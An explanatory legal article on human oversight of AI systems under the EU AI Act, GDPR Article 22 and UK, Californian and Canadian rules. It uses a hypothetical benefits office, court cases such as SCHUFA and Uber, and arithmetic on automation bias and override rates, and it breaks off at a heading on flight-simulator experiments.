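# Testing human oversight of AI as a legal requirement: competence, authority to override and automation bias

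## What the EU AI Act requires of the person overseeing an AI system

In AI law, human oversight means that a person watches what an AI system produces and can step in when it goes wrong. The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, makes this a legal duty for AI systems that pose serious risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its strictest duties cover two kinds of high-risk AI system. The first is AI intended for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. The second is AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, where the product needs a third-party assessment before sale.

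Two organisations and one person share the work of oversight. The provider develops the AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. The overseer is the natural person (a human, not a company) whom the deployer assigns to watch the system's outputs and intervene when needed.

An organisation can easily appear to meet a duty of this kind by appointing an overseer, sending that person on a course and putting an override button on the screen, even if the overseer goes on approving whatever the system recommends. To check whether the duty is really being met, a regulator first has to establish what the law requires and who has to do it.

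### A benefits office and its caseworkers

In a hypothetical example, a benefits office in a European city uses an AI system to help decide about 1,000 applications a month for emergency housing aid. The system reads each application form and its attachments, recommends granting or refusing the aid, and flags apparent problems in the file, such as a missing payslip. A caseworker sees the recommendation, can open the file, and then accepts or overrides it. Overriding an output means disregarding, changing or reversing it. The software company that sells the system is the provider, the office is the deployer, and the caseworkers are the overseers.

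The office's system is high-risk because Annex III covers AI that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential public assistance. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview for the public, says caution is needed because people often cannot find out why an AI system produced a given output. That makes it hard to establish whether an applicant for a public benefit has been unfairly disadvantaged.

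The office's software can still be high-risk even if it only advises and caseworkers take every decision. In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May 2026, the European Commission took the view that human involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk class. Article 14 of the Act supports this reading because it refers in particular to high-risk systems that provide "information or recommendations for decisions to be taken by natural persons". No such systems could exist if a human decision-maker were enough to take a system out of the class.

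Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems from being classified as high-risk, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task. A tool that sorted the office's post by date might qualify, but a system that recommends refusing someone aid does more than that. The exemption also excludes any Annex III system that profiles people, and software that evaluates an applicant's finances usually does.

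The general part of the guidelines, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), states that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission extended its consultation on the draft to 23 July 2026 and promised a final text by the end of the year. No final text had appeared by early December.

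### What the provider must build in

Article 14 concerns the system itself. Its first paragraph requires the provider to build the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively for as long as it is in use (consolidated text of July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page).

Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both when the deployer uses the system as intended and when someone misuses it in a reasonably foreseeable way. Oversight matters most where these risks persist even though the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy and cybersecurity. The errors that reach the overseer are therefore the ones that earlier safeguards missed.

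Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider could build in a screen that shows the applicant's documents beside the recommendation. It could also instruct the office using the system to have a second caseworker reread every tenth refusal.

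Paragraph 4 is the most concrete. The provider must supply the system in such a way that overseers are able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- (a) understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output";
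- (c) interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available;
- (d) decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in the system's operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

Points (d) and (e) differ in scale. A caseworker who rejects a single recommendation uses the power in point (d). Someone who notices that the system has recommended refusing every applicant from one postcode since Monday's software update needs the power in point (e), which the office may well have given only to a supervisor.

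Point (b) is weaker than the points around it because it concerns awareness. An overseer can be fully aware of automation bias and still give in to it, and whether awareness is enough in law is an open question. More generally, paragraph 4 deals with what overseers are able to do. A provider can comply with it before any caseworker uses the system, and compliance does not show whether caseworkers will use the abilities the system gives them.

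Paragraph 5 adds a double check for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive the double check in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, although a false match in these fields can lead to a person losing their liberty. Article 14 does not otherwise prescribe how many people must look at an output. The benefits office falls outside paragraph 5, so it may leave each decision to a single caseworker.

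### Whom the deployer must assign

The deployer's central duty is to choose overseers who have "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need (Article 26(2), as given on the European Commission's *Article 26* page).

The Act defines none of these four nouns, and it sets no minimum training hours, required qualification or test. What counts as "necessary" has to depend on the task, so an overseer presumably needs enough of each to do the five things in Article 14(4) with the particular system and in the particular office. Support is the vaguest of the four. It could include enough time per case, access to the full file, a colleague to consult, and a manager who does not hold overrides against staff. Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources for carrying out the provider's oversight measures, so two offices with the same software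 may lawfully run oversight in quite different ways.

Because of that freedom, organisations may rely on weak evidence of compliance. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams point to an organisational chart and assume that it is enough for Article 26(2). But a chart cannot show that a caseworker understands the system, or that anyone has ever overruled it.

Organisations may confuse this duty with the more general one in Article 4, which used to oblige providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among their staff. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, softened that duty. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. The lawmakers cited the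 burden on smaller companies. They left Articles 14 and 26(2) unchanged, so the stricter requirement still applies to high-risk systems. An online AI course for all staff may well satisfy Article 4, but the benefits office must still be able to explain why a particular caseworker is competent to oversee this system.

Other duties on deployers produce records an auditor can use later. The office must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep any automatically generated logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when caseworkers follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. It must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them.

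As a public body, the office must also write a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27, which includes a description of how it will carry out human oversight. It must complete the assessment before it starts using the system and notify the regulator of the results. The European Commission has drafted a questionnaire for this assessment. According to the Commission's notice of 16 November 2026, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the public can comment on the draft until 15 January 2027.

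Official guidance on Article 26 could clarify what "competence", "training", "authority" and "support" mean. The 2026 amendments require the Commission to issue guidelines on the article but set no deadline for them, and it had published none by early December 2026.

### Competence, authority and protection against bias

Together, Articles 14 and 26(2) contain three objectives that an auditor can examine separately, although the Act does not list them this way.

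Competence means that the overseer knows enough to recognise a wrong output. This definition is based on points (a) and (c) of Article 14(4) and on the words "competence" and "training" in Article 26(2). A caseworker must know both the rules on housing aid and the software's weaknesses, such as a tendency to misread the accounts of self-employed applicants.

Authority to override means that the overseer can reject an output, or get the system stopped, in practice as well as on paper. It is based on Article 14(4)(d) and (e), and on Article 26(2), which requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary "authority" and "support". If every override means twenty minutes of extra forms and an awkward talk with a manager, a caseworker has little power to override in practice.

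Protection against automation bias is the hardest requirement to define. It means that working arrangements keep a competent and authorised person from simply accepting the system's output. Its most direct source is Article 14(4)(b), together with the word "effectively" in Article 14(1).

An organisation can succeed at any one of competence, authority to override and guarding against automation bias, and still fail at the others. A caseworker with fifteen years' experience may know which refusals are wrong but need a manager's signature to change them. A second caseworker may have full power to override the software but not know that it misreads self-employed income. A third, competent and authorised, may have stopped opening the files after seeing 400 correct recommendations in a row. More training would help only the second caseworker, and an auditor who looked only at training records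 would miss the other two problems.

### Errors of trust and errors of distrust

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on the output of an automated system. It leads to two kinds of mistake. In a commission error, the overseer follows a wrong output. For example, the system counts a one-off insurance payment as monthly income and recommends refusal, and the caseworker signs. In an omission error, the overseer misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, the applicant has attached a letter of dismissal, but the system does not flag it and the caseworker does not read it, having come to assume that unflagged files have no problems.

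Under-reliance is the rejection of correct outputs, which researchers also study as algorithm aversion. Article 14(4)(b) mentions only over-reliance, but a caseworker who distrusts the software and changes a correct "grant" to a refusal harms the applicant as much as one who signs an incorrect refusal.

A measure of oversight has to count overrides of both wrong and right outputs. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer overrides, and the false-override rate is the share of right outputs overridden. The override rate is the share of all outputs overridden.

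Suppose that two teams of caseworkers each review 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong.

| | North team | South team |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides of wrong recommendations (out of 100) | 60 | 15 |
| Overrides of right recommendations (out of 900) | 45 | 90 |
| Detection rate | 60% | 15% |
| False-override rate | 5% | 10% |
| Override rate | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 85 | 175 |

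Both teams override 105 recommendations, so their override rates are identical. But the North team's overrides reduce the number of wrong decisions from 100 to 85, while the South team's raise it from 100 to 175, which is worse than if the South team had overridden nothing.

The arithmetic is general. Write *e* for the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-override rate. Then

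override rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

When a decision has only two options, such as grant and refuse, overriding the system's output corrects a wrong decision or introduces a new error. Review therefore reduces the number of wrong decisions only if *e* × *d* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*. If the system is wrong one time in ten, the detection rate has to be more than nine times the false-override rate. The North team meets this condition with a ratio of 12, but the South team, with a ratio of 1.5, does not. The condition gets harder to meet as the software improves. If only one output in a hundred is wrong, the detection rate has to be more than 99 times the false-override rate, so a caseworker who overrides 2% of the correct recommendations will add more errors than they remove, even if they catch every wrong one.

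These numbers give all mistakes equal weight, but a wrong refusal may leave a family without a home, while a wrong grant costs the city some money. It therefore makes sense to calculate the rates separately for grants and refusals. The numbers also leave out omission errors like the one in the dismissal letter, where a flag is missing, so the caseworker has no warning to accept or reject. An auditor needs to count those errors separately.

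The table is also hard to apply in practice because it assumes that somebody knows which 100 recommendations were wrong. In daily work, nobody at the office knows this, or they would have corrected the errors. If the office logs caseworkers' decisions, it can calculate its override rate from its records, but it cannot calculate the other two rates without an independent way of establishing the right answer.

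### Whether a safeguard could work, and whether it did

To auditors, a control is an arrangement meant to reduce a stated risk. They assess every control separately for design effectiveness, which is whether it would reduce the risk if people carried it out as described, and operating effectiveness, which is whether it worked as described over a period.

To stop caseworkers from following the software without thinking, the benefits office might require them to read the file and record their own view before the system reveals its recommendation. To judge the design of this rule, an auditor reads it and tries the screen. If the system accepts a single full stop as a caseworker's "own view", the design is flawed. To judge the rule's operation, the auditor samples decisions from a period such as January to June and checks whether the caseworker recorded a real view each time before the recommendation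 appeared.

Checking the design first matters because evidence that people followed a bad design is worth little. Full attendance at a training course, for example, is not evidence of competence if the course never covers the software's errors. People can also stop following a good design within weeks, once a backlog builds up and a manager quietly tells them to skip the first step. An inspector who visits for a day can learn a good deal about the design but very little about what happened over the previous six months.

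This distinction also helps separate the two articles. The provider must comply with Article 14 before placing the system on the market, when no caseworker has yet used it on real cases, so the evidence at that stage is mostly about design. Both questions arise for the deployer. Article 26(2) reads as a rule about whom to assign, and it does not explicitly require the deployer to show that those people catch errors.

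### Dates and fines

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council attributed the postponements to the late arrival of technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

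These are harmonised standards, a type of European technical standard. Once the EU's Official Journal cites them, anyone who follows them is presumed to conform with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated on 21 October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. The rest, including the one planned for human oversight, were still in development.

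If a system was on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply only once its design changes significantly. A system counts as on the market from the date the first unit of that type and model went on sale. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. So if the software company first sold its benefits system in 2027 and has not significantly redesigned it since, the city office may have until August 2030 to comply. If the company launches it in January 2028, the duties apply from the first day.

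By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where sectoral product law already gives equivalent protection. In those cases, it may limit the application of several articles of the Act, including Article 14 but not Article 26. A hospital would therefore still have to assign competent overseers to an AI diagnostic device, even if medical-device law governed part of the provider's design duty instead of the Act. For AI in machinery, machinery law has largely replaced the Act, and the Commission must add corresponding requirements to it.

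Under Article 99, a provider that breaches its obligations, including the design duty in Article 14, or a deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Giving regulators incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, such as altered training records, can bring a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the limit is the lower of the two figures, and the 2026 amendments extended that relief to somewhat larger "small mid-cap" companies without changing the amounts. Each member state decides how far its regulators may fine public authorities. In some countries, the benefits office might therefore face no fine for assigning the wrong people, even though the company that sold it the software could still be fined for a badly designed screen.

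## How laws and courts tell real human involvement from token involvement

Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so no court has yet ruled on whether an organisation met them. Courts and regulators have more experience with a related problem in data protection law, where they must decide whether a person really took part in a decision or only signed off a computer's output. Token involvement is formal participation that does not affect the result. European data protection authorities treat a decision with token involvement as if no human had taken part.

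A French law of January 1978 barred courts from basing judgments of a person's behaviour solely on automated processing, as Rijo (2026) recounts in *Explaining automated decision-making*. The EU turned this rule into a general right in 1995 and carried it over into the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 applies to a decision about a person that is "based solely on automated processing" and has a legal effect on that person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a social benefit has a legal effect, so whether Article 22 applies to the benefits office in the earlier example depends on whether its decisions are based "solely" on automated processing.

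Article 22 does not apply if the caseworkers take a real part in each decision. If their part is only token, the decision must be necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the applicant's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must also let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain its own safeguards.

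The GDPR does not define human involvement. The European data protection authorities issued guidelines on it in 2017 and revised them in 2018, but the guidelines do not bind the courts. They require a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. Routinely applying a computer-generated profile without influencing the result does not count as human involvement. The authorities also read Article 22 as a prohibition that protects people whether or not they invoke it. According to Rijo, the European Commission later tried to change this reading.

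Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the required level of human involvement is still unclear, and that an outsider can almost never prove that a human actually made a decision.

### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten this part of it. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers can also make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, declaring that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement, so what counts could change without a new Act.

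Token human involvement has milder legal consequences in the UK than in the EU. A UK organisation may generally take significant decisions by computer alone if it tells the people affected and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new test on 31 March 2026. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, the person involved should:

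- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should apply these criteria to every decision about a person. The ICO rejects occasional spot checks because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. If the benefits office let its software decide alone and had a caseworker reread every tenth refusal, the other nine would still be solely automated.

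The review also has to come before the organisation applies the decision, while the reviewer can still change it. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as involvement. In the draft's example of a review that does count, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a human resources manager looks at the data before deciding whether to issue a warning. Organisations should keep a record of how the person took part.

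The list covers competence and authority well, but it is less useful for identifying a reviewer who has both and has stopped paying attention. The ICO addressed that case more directly in a 2019 blog post, which the law-firm site Data Protection Report summarised in *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). The regulator warned that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. Both conditions must be met, because a reviewer who agrees with a very accurate system 99 times out of 100 may be doing the job well. The ICO added that reviewers must be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system.

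The guidance is still a draft. The ICO's consultation on it closed on 29 May 2026. *AdTech 3.0* (2026), an ICO report on online advertising, still listed the ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming on 13 November. The final version will inform a statutory code of practice, which the ICO says it has not yet developed (*Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026).

The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision. An override button that nobody ever presses could therefore be enough to keep a decision out of that category, whereas the general test requires someone to use the opportunity.

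Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, points out that people lose the specific safeguards of Article 22C once a decision passes the general test of meaningful human involvement, even where AI strongly influences the outcome. An organisation therefore has a reason to describe its reviewers as more active than they are. For public bodies, Huq turns to the *Tameside* duty, an older rule of English public law that requires a decision-maker to take reasonable steps to gather the information the decision needs.

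LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local authorities written with the law firm Shoosmiths, treats human review both as a factor in whether a decision is solely automated and as a separate compliance task under wider data protection law. A council that has shown its decisions fall outside the rules on automation may still have to show that its reviews are timely, meaningful and competent.

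### California and Canada

Under the California privacy regulator's rules, human involvement requires a person who knows how to interpret and use the technology's output, reviews it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If any of the three is missing, the business is using the technology in place of human decision-making. It must then, with some exceptions, tell consumers in advance, let them opt out and explain the technology on request. The rules cover significant decisions by businesses in fields such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. State officials approved them in September 2025, and according to Rijo the duties on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027.

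Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to rate a system's likely impact on a scale from I to IV. At levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision. A tired official who approves every recommendation would still formally meet this requirement.

| Law | Human involvement it requires | Consequence if that is missing | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
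| GDPR, Article 22, with the European guidelines | Meaningful review by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, who considers all relevant data | Prohibited unless necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent | Applies since May 2018; guidelines not binding on courts |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | "Meaningful human involvement"; five criteria in the ICO's draft | Generally allowed, with safeguards | In force since 5 February 2026; guidance in draft |
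| California's privacy rules | Knowledge of how to use the output, review of it with other information, authority to change the decision | Notice, opt-out and access duties, with exceptions | Approved; duties apply from 1 January 2027 |
| Canada's federal directive | A human makes the final decision at impact levels III and IV | The department breaches the directive | In force for federal departments |

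The European guidelines, the ICO's draft and California's rules all require reviewers to have authority and some form of competence, and to pay attention to information beyond the computer's answer. An auditor can check authority and competence in advance from job descriptions, system permissions and training. Whether a reviewer really looked at the other information has to be checked for each decision, and the disputes below are mostly about what happened in individual decisions.

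### A credit score that lenders followed

SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, and she asked the company how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that defence on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court was persuaded by how banks behaved in practice. According to the German court that had referred the case, they refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The judges were also concerned that a different ruling would leave a gap in protection, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated and SCHUFA could avoid the duty to explain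 by saying that the bank had made the decision.

The ruling makes it harder to rely on the mere presence of a human at the end of a process. Laux and Ruschemeier read it as asking courts to consider whether the earlier automated step was decisive, even if the person who takes the final decision has the formal and substantive power to decide otherwise. But the case involved two separate companies and a customer who could get an explanation from neither. The Court did not examine how bank employees reviewed applications, so the ruling gives little guidance on how much weight a caseworker may give to a recommendation within a single office.

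### Uber's fraud reviewers

Two Dutch rulings address the quality of human review. Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts and ended their contracts after its software flagged them for possible fraud. The drivers argued that a computer had in effect dismissed them.

Uber won at first in the Amsterdam District Court. It told the court that a specialised team investigated every fraud signal, using internal protocols and its own experience, and that two of its employees had to agree before Uber closed an account. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber*, a law firm's summary, reports that the court found meaningful human intervention on the basis of this explanation.

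The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding on 4 April 2023, holding that the decisions about three of the drivers rested solely on automated processing. The court knew about the protocols, one of which required employees to analyse facts beyond the software's information before confirming or ruling out fraud, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. But it found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers.

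Uber's arrangement was good on paper, with trained staff, a written procedure, a requirement to look beyond the software and a rule that two people must agree. The district court accepted evidence of what auditors call design effectiveness, but the appeal court was not satisfied that the arrangement had worked in these drivers' cases. To be safe under the appeal court's approach, a deployer needs to be able to show what its reviewers did in a particular file.

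On the same day, the court ruled on a claim against Ola, another ride-hailing company. WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*, lists what the drivers wanted to know, including how Ola used a "fraud probability score" and an "earning profile" for each driver. The court ordered Ola to explain how it used both. The dispute was mainly about access to information, but drivers need to know that a score exists before they can argue that nobody reviewed it.

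### The 2026 fine and the UK recruitment inquiry

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, mainly for automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. Uber had suspended drivers automatically when it suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. The French regulator, CNIL, worked on the case with the Dutch authority, and its notice, *Automated decisions* (2026), gives the "complete absence of human intervention" in the process as the deciding fact.

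Uber disputes this in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report by Sterling. The company says that it never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that drivers could challenge them. It also says that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, from the European Data Protection Board, records that Uber has appealed and that there is no final judgment.

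Part of Uber's defence concerns human review after a suspension. But a driver whose account is blocked on Monday and restored by a human on Thursday has lost three days' income because of a decision that no human made. Under the ICO's draft guidance, such a review would not count as real human involvement, because it comes after the decision has taken effect.

The largest penalty in this field concerns missing review, so it offers little guidance on poor review, which is the harder problem for most organisations with an overseer in place. A pending Dutch class action may add another ruling on missing review rather than poor review. In Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a foundation claims that Uber also breaks Article 22 by setting fares and allocating rides without human intervention. Nobody could review each of those decisions in the seconds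 available, so the court may have to decide whether they are significant enough for Article 22 to apply.

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, gathered information about recruitment from 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO concluded many employers were probably relying on solely automated decisions. Employers often described their tools as decision support, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*, but the regulator often found no meaningful human involvement. A recruiter who interviews the top twenty candidates on a ranked list may feel fully in charge of the hiring, even though the software alone determined the outcome for the candidate in 300th place.

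### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated false debts after the government removed people from a process that had depended on them. From 2015 to 2019, the welfare agency compared the income that benefit recipients reported each fortnight with their annual tax records. If these differed and the recipient did not provide payslips or other proof, the system could spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculate a debt from that. Someone who worked from January to June and claimed benefits from July to December would appear to have earned money all year, and so to owe some of the benefits back.

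In July 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". It found that the scheme's income averaging had no proper legal basis, and that officials had been advised of this before the scheme began. Staff had previously investigated income mismatches themselves. Under Robodebt, the agency left recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes years after their employers had stopped keeping records.

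Assigning a caseworker to every file would not by itself have prevented the harm. An official who carefully checked the arithmetic but had to use the same averaging formula would have approved thousands of unlawful debts. To prevent them, somebody needed the competence to see that the method was wrong and the authority to stop it for everyone. That authority is closer to the "stop" power in Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act than to the power to override one output.

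### Why cases give a partial picture

Courts hear only disputed failures, and only a small share of those. The person affected has to know that software played a role, suspect that nobody checked it and have the means to complain. A human rights organisation represented the 171 French drivers whose complaints led to the Dutch fine. A rejected job applicant usually has no such help and may never learn that a ranking tool was involved. People who benefit from an error have no reason to complain, so a caseworker who approves every mistaken recommendation to grant will not appear in the case reports.

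The cases therefore cannot show how common token involvement is. A regulator's inquiry avoids part of this problem because it can start without a complaint, but 30 employers are too few to give a rate for a whole economy. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) only cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

Court findings also depend on what each side managed to prove. The Amsterdam appeal court was not satisfied with Uber's account of its reviews, but it did not watch the reviewers at work. Neither court measured a detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers overrode. An organisation that wins such a case has shown that its staff took part, but they may still have missed most of the errors.

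### Taking part and being able to oversee

Article 22 GDPR concerns whether a person took a real part in a particular decision, while Article 14 of the AI Act concerns whether people can oversee the system effectively.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish two causal roles a person can have in a decision. A person acts as a gate if no decision can be issued without them, and as a switch if the system produces decisions by itself but the person can step in to change or stop them. Lawyers commonly read Article 22 as requiring a gate. Baum and Laux argue that oversight under the AI Act is a form of switch that also requires the person to be prepared for and capable of effective intervention. One employee can have both roles. A caseworker who must sign every decision is a gate even if signing has become routine, so a signature alone is poor evidence of oversight.

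Three versions of the benefits office show how the results can diverge.

In one example, caseworkers read every application in full and reach their own conclusions, treating the recommendation as one piece of information among many. Article 22 does not apply because people are making the decisions. But the software company has told them nothing about the system's weaknesses and has given them no way to halt it, so the company has failed to meet Article 14.

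In another example, the software sends out each refusal after 48 hours unless an overseer intervenes. The overseers are experts who watch the results on a well-designed screen and can hold back any refusal or stop the system. This might well be effective oversight under the AI Act, but the refusals that no overseer opened would still be solely automated decisions under the GDPR.

In the third, harder version, trained caseworkers with full authority sign every decision and know about automation bias, but the recommendation determines the outcome in almost every case. Laux and Ruschemeier argue from SCHUFA that these can still be automated decisions under Article 22, even if the provider and the office have complied with Articles 14(4)(b) and 26(2). They reason that the Court looked at the decision process as a whole, while the AI Act regulates how the provider designs the system and how the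 deployer organises its use.

The EU's data protection authorities were more optimistic in their 2021 comments on the draft AI Act. They wrote that qualified human oversight could ensure respect for the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. The two positions are compatible if "could" means that good oversight may produce real participation in each decision but doesn't guarantee it. An office therefore has to check that people do participate, and it cannot rely on its AI Act file alone to show this to the data protection regulator.

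### Is it enough to warn overseers about automation bias?

Article 14(4)(b) of the EU AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Suppose a software company puts a clear warning about this bias in its manual, and caseworkers read and remember it but keep approving the software's wrong refusals. The main legal dispute about this provision is whether such a company has complied.

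Laux and Ruschemeier expect many providers to treat the requirement in Article 14(4) of the EU AI Act to make people aware of automation bias as a simple duty to notify. They reject that reading because Article 14(1) uses the word "effectively", which they argue makes effectiveness the legal standard for the measures in paragraph 4 as well. A provider that never assesses whether its warning made anyone aware makes the requirement meaningless. They also argue that because the purpose of making people aware of a bias is to reduce it, Article 14 should require measures that make automation bias less likely, and its occurrence could serve as evidence that the provider had failed.

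They also extend the duty to deployers. Article 26(2) does not mention automation bias, but it is hard to decide what training and support are "necessary" without looking at Article 14. Deployers also control many of the causes of automation bias, such as workload, time pressure and the working environment. For example, a provider that designs a sensible screen still cannot stop a manager from giving one caseworker 90 files a day.

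A company facing a fine could fairly reply that the text never required it to guarantee a change in other people's psychology. The lawmakers wrote "remain aware of the possible tendency" when they could have written "prevent" or "reduce". Even "effectively", in Article 14(1), describes the oversight people must be *able* to carry out. And paragraph 4 applies only "as appropriate and proportionate".

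The drafting history offers some support for this reply. Laux and Ruschemeier quote an opinion in which the European Parliament called for safety by design, meaningful oversight and training "in order to overcome such automation bias". The final Act's explanatory recitals do not include that language. Laux and Ruschemeier also acknowledge that the Act's cautious wording may reflect scientific uncertainty about what causes automation bias in high-risk uses of AI and which remedies work.

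A further, practical objection is that a provider whose only legal concern is over-reliance could design its system to make users doubt it, for example by attaching a warning to every output. Caseworkers would then catch more wrong recommendations but also reject more correct ones. Laux and Ruschemeier recognise this risk of overcorrection. This is partly why they want the future harmonised standards to refer to the state of research on how people work with AI in general, including their tendency to distrust it.

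On the text alone, their argument is strong against the bare warning on page 60. A provider that doesn't know whether overseers noticed the warning can hardly claim to have enabled them to remain aware of automation bias. The further step, from requiring awareness to requiring an actual reduction in bias, rests more on the law's purpose than on the wording of point (b). But that step may not need point (b). If an interface reliably lulls competent people into approving errors, a regulator could argue that they cannot oversee the system effectively, and that the provider has breached Article 14(1) directly.

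Until a court or a harmonised standard settles the matter, what an auditor has to look for depends on which reading is used. If notice is enough, the auditor checks that the manual contains it. If overseers must actually be aware, the auditor interviews the caseworkers. If the measure must reduce automation bias, the auditor needs evidence of how often caseworkers follow wrong recommendations with and without the measure.

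## Experiments on how often people follow wrong AI advice

Unlike the benefits office, experimenters can measure how often people follow wrong advice, because they already know the right answers to the cases they use. They have people decide with and without advice, some of it deliberately wrong, and measure how much the wrong advice lowers accuracy.

The measured fall in accuracy depends on the comparison. Suppose caseworkers decide 70 out of 100 test files correctly on their own, 90 when the software gives them the right recommendation, and 50 when it gives them the wrong one. Wrong advice lowers their accuracy by 20 percentage points compared with working alone. The gap between right and wrong advice is 40 points, but half of that is the benefit of right advice rather than automation bias. An experimenter could also look only at the 70 files that caseworkers got right alone, and report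 that wrong advice made them abandon at least 20 of those correct answers, or 29%. Researchers publish all three measures, so a larger number doesn't always mean a stronger bias.

### Flight simulators and the role of attention

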